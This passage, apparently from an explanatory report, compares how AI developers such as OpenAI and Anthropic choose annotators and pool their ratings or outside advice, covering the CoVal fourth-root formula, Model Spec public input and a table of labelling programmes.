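The formula does not account for expertise. Everyone's rating counts equally within each criterion, but the fourth root limits the advantage of having many raters. A criterion that 16 people rate at +4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8 points. When a participant adds a criterion, only that participant rates it, so a single rating of +8 also contributes 8 points. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, the same as a criterion nobody cares about.

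The full dataset keeps these conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. They present the dataset as a way to study disagreement and say the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI made the final decisions itself when it used public opinion to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In August 2025, it reported that it had collected views from more than 1,000 people, adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility".

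Experts can also influence a model without labelling anything. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for feedback on the document, which Anthropic uses in training. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic in late March to discuss how to teach a chatbot to be good. The developer decides how much of such advice to follow, and there is no number that outsiders could compare with an annotator's weight.

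### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | Selection of annotators | Pooling rule |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Agreement with researchers, written answers and self-assessment | Equal weights, usually with one annotator per comparison |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Mainly quality of conversations | Equal weight for each comparison |
| Sparrow, classifier test | Tutorial and comprehension checks | A rule is broken if either rater says so |
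| OpenAI's clinicians, 2025 | Clinical profession | Not stated in the announcement |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | Adjudication by three or more physicians |
| *CoVal* | Members of the public | Average rating times the fourth root of the number of raters |

Developers rarely publish each annotator's labels, so outsiders can seldom test how different weights would have changed the pooled labels. HealthBench is an exception, and so is *CoVal*, since OpenAI's *Public input on model behavior* lists a file of information about individual *CoVal* annotators. With such data, a researcher could pool the same labels in several ways and count how many results changed.

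Measuring how weighting affects a chatbot would require training the same model on the same labels with different weights. Comparing InstructGPT with Anthropic's chatbot would not isolate this effect, because the two projects also used different models, workers and instructions. For example, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, while Anthropic collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm. OpenAI could have made a better comparison by also training a model on labels from the unscreened group it hired.
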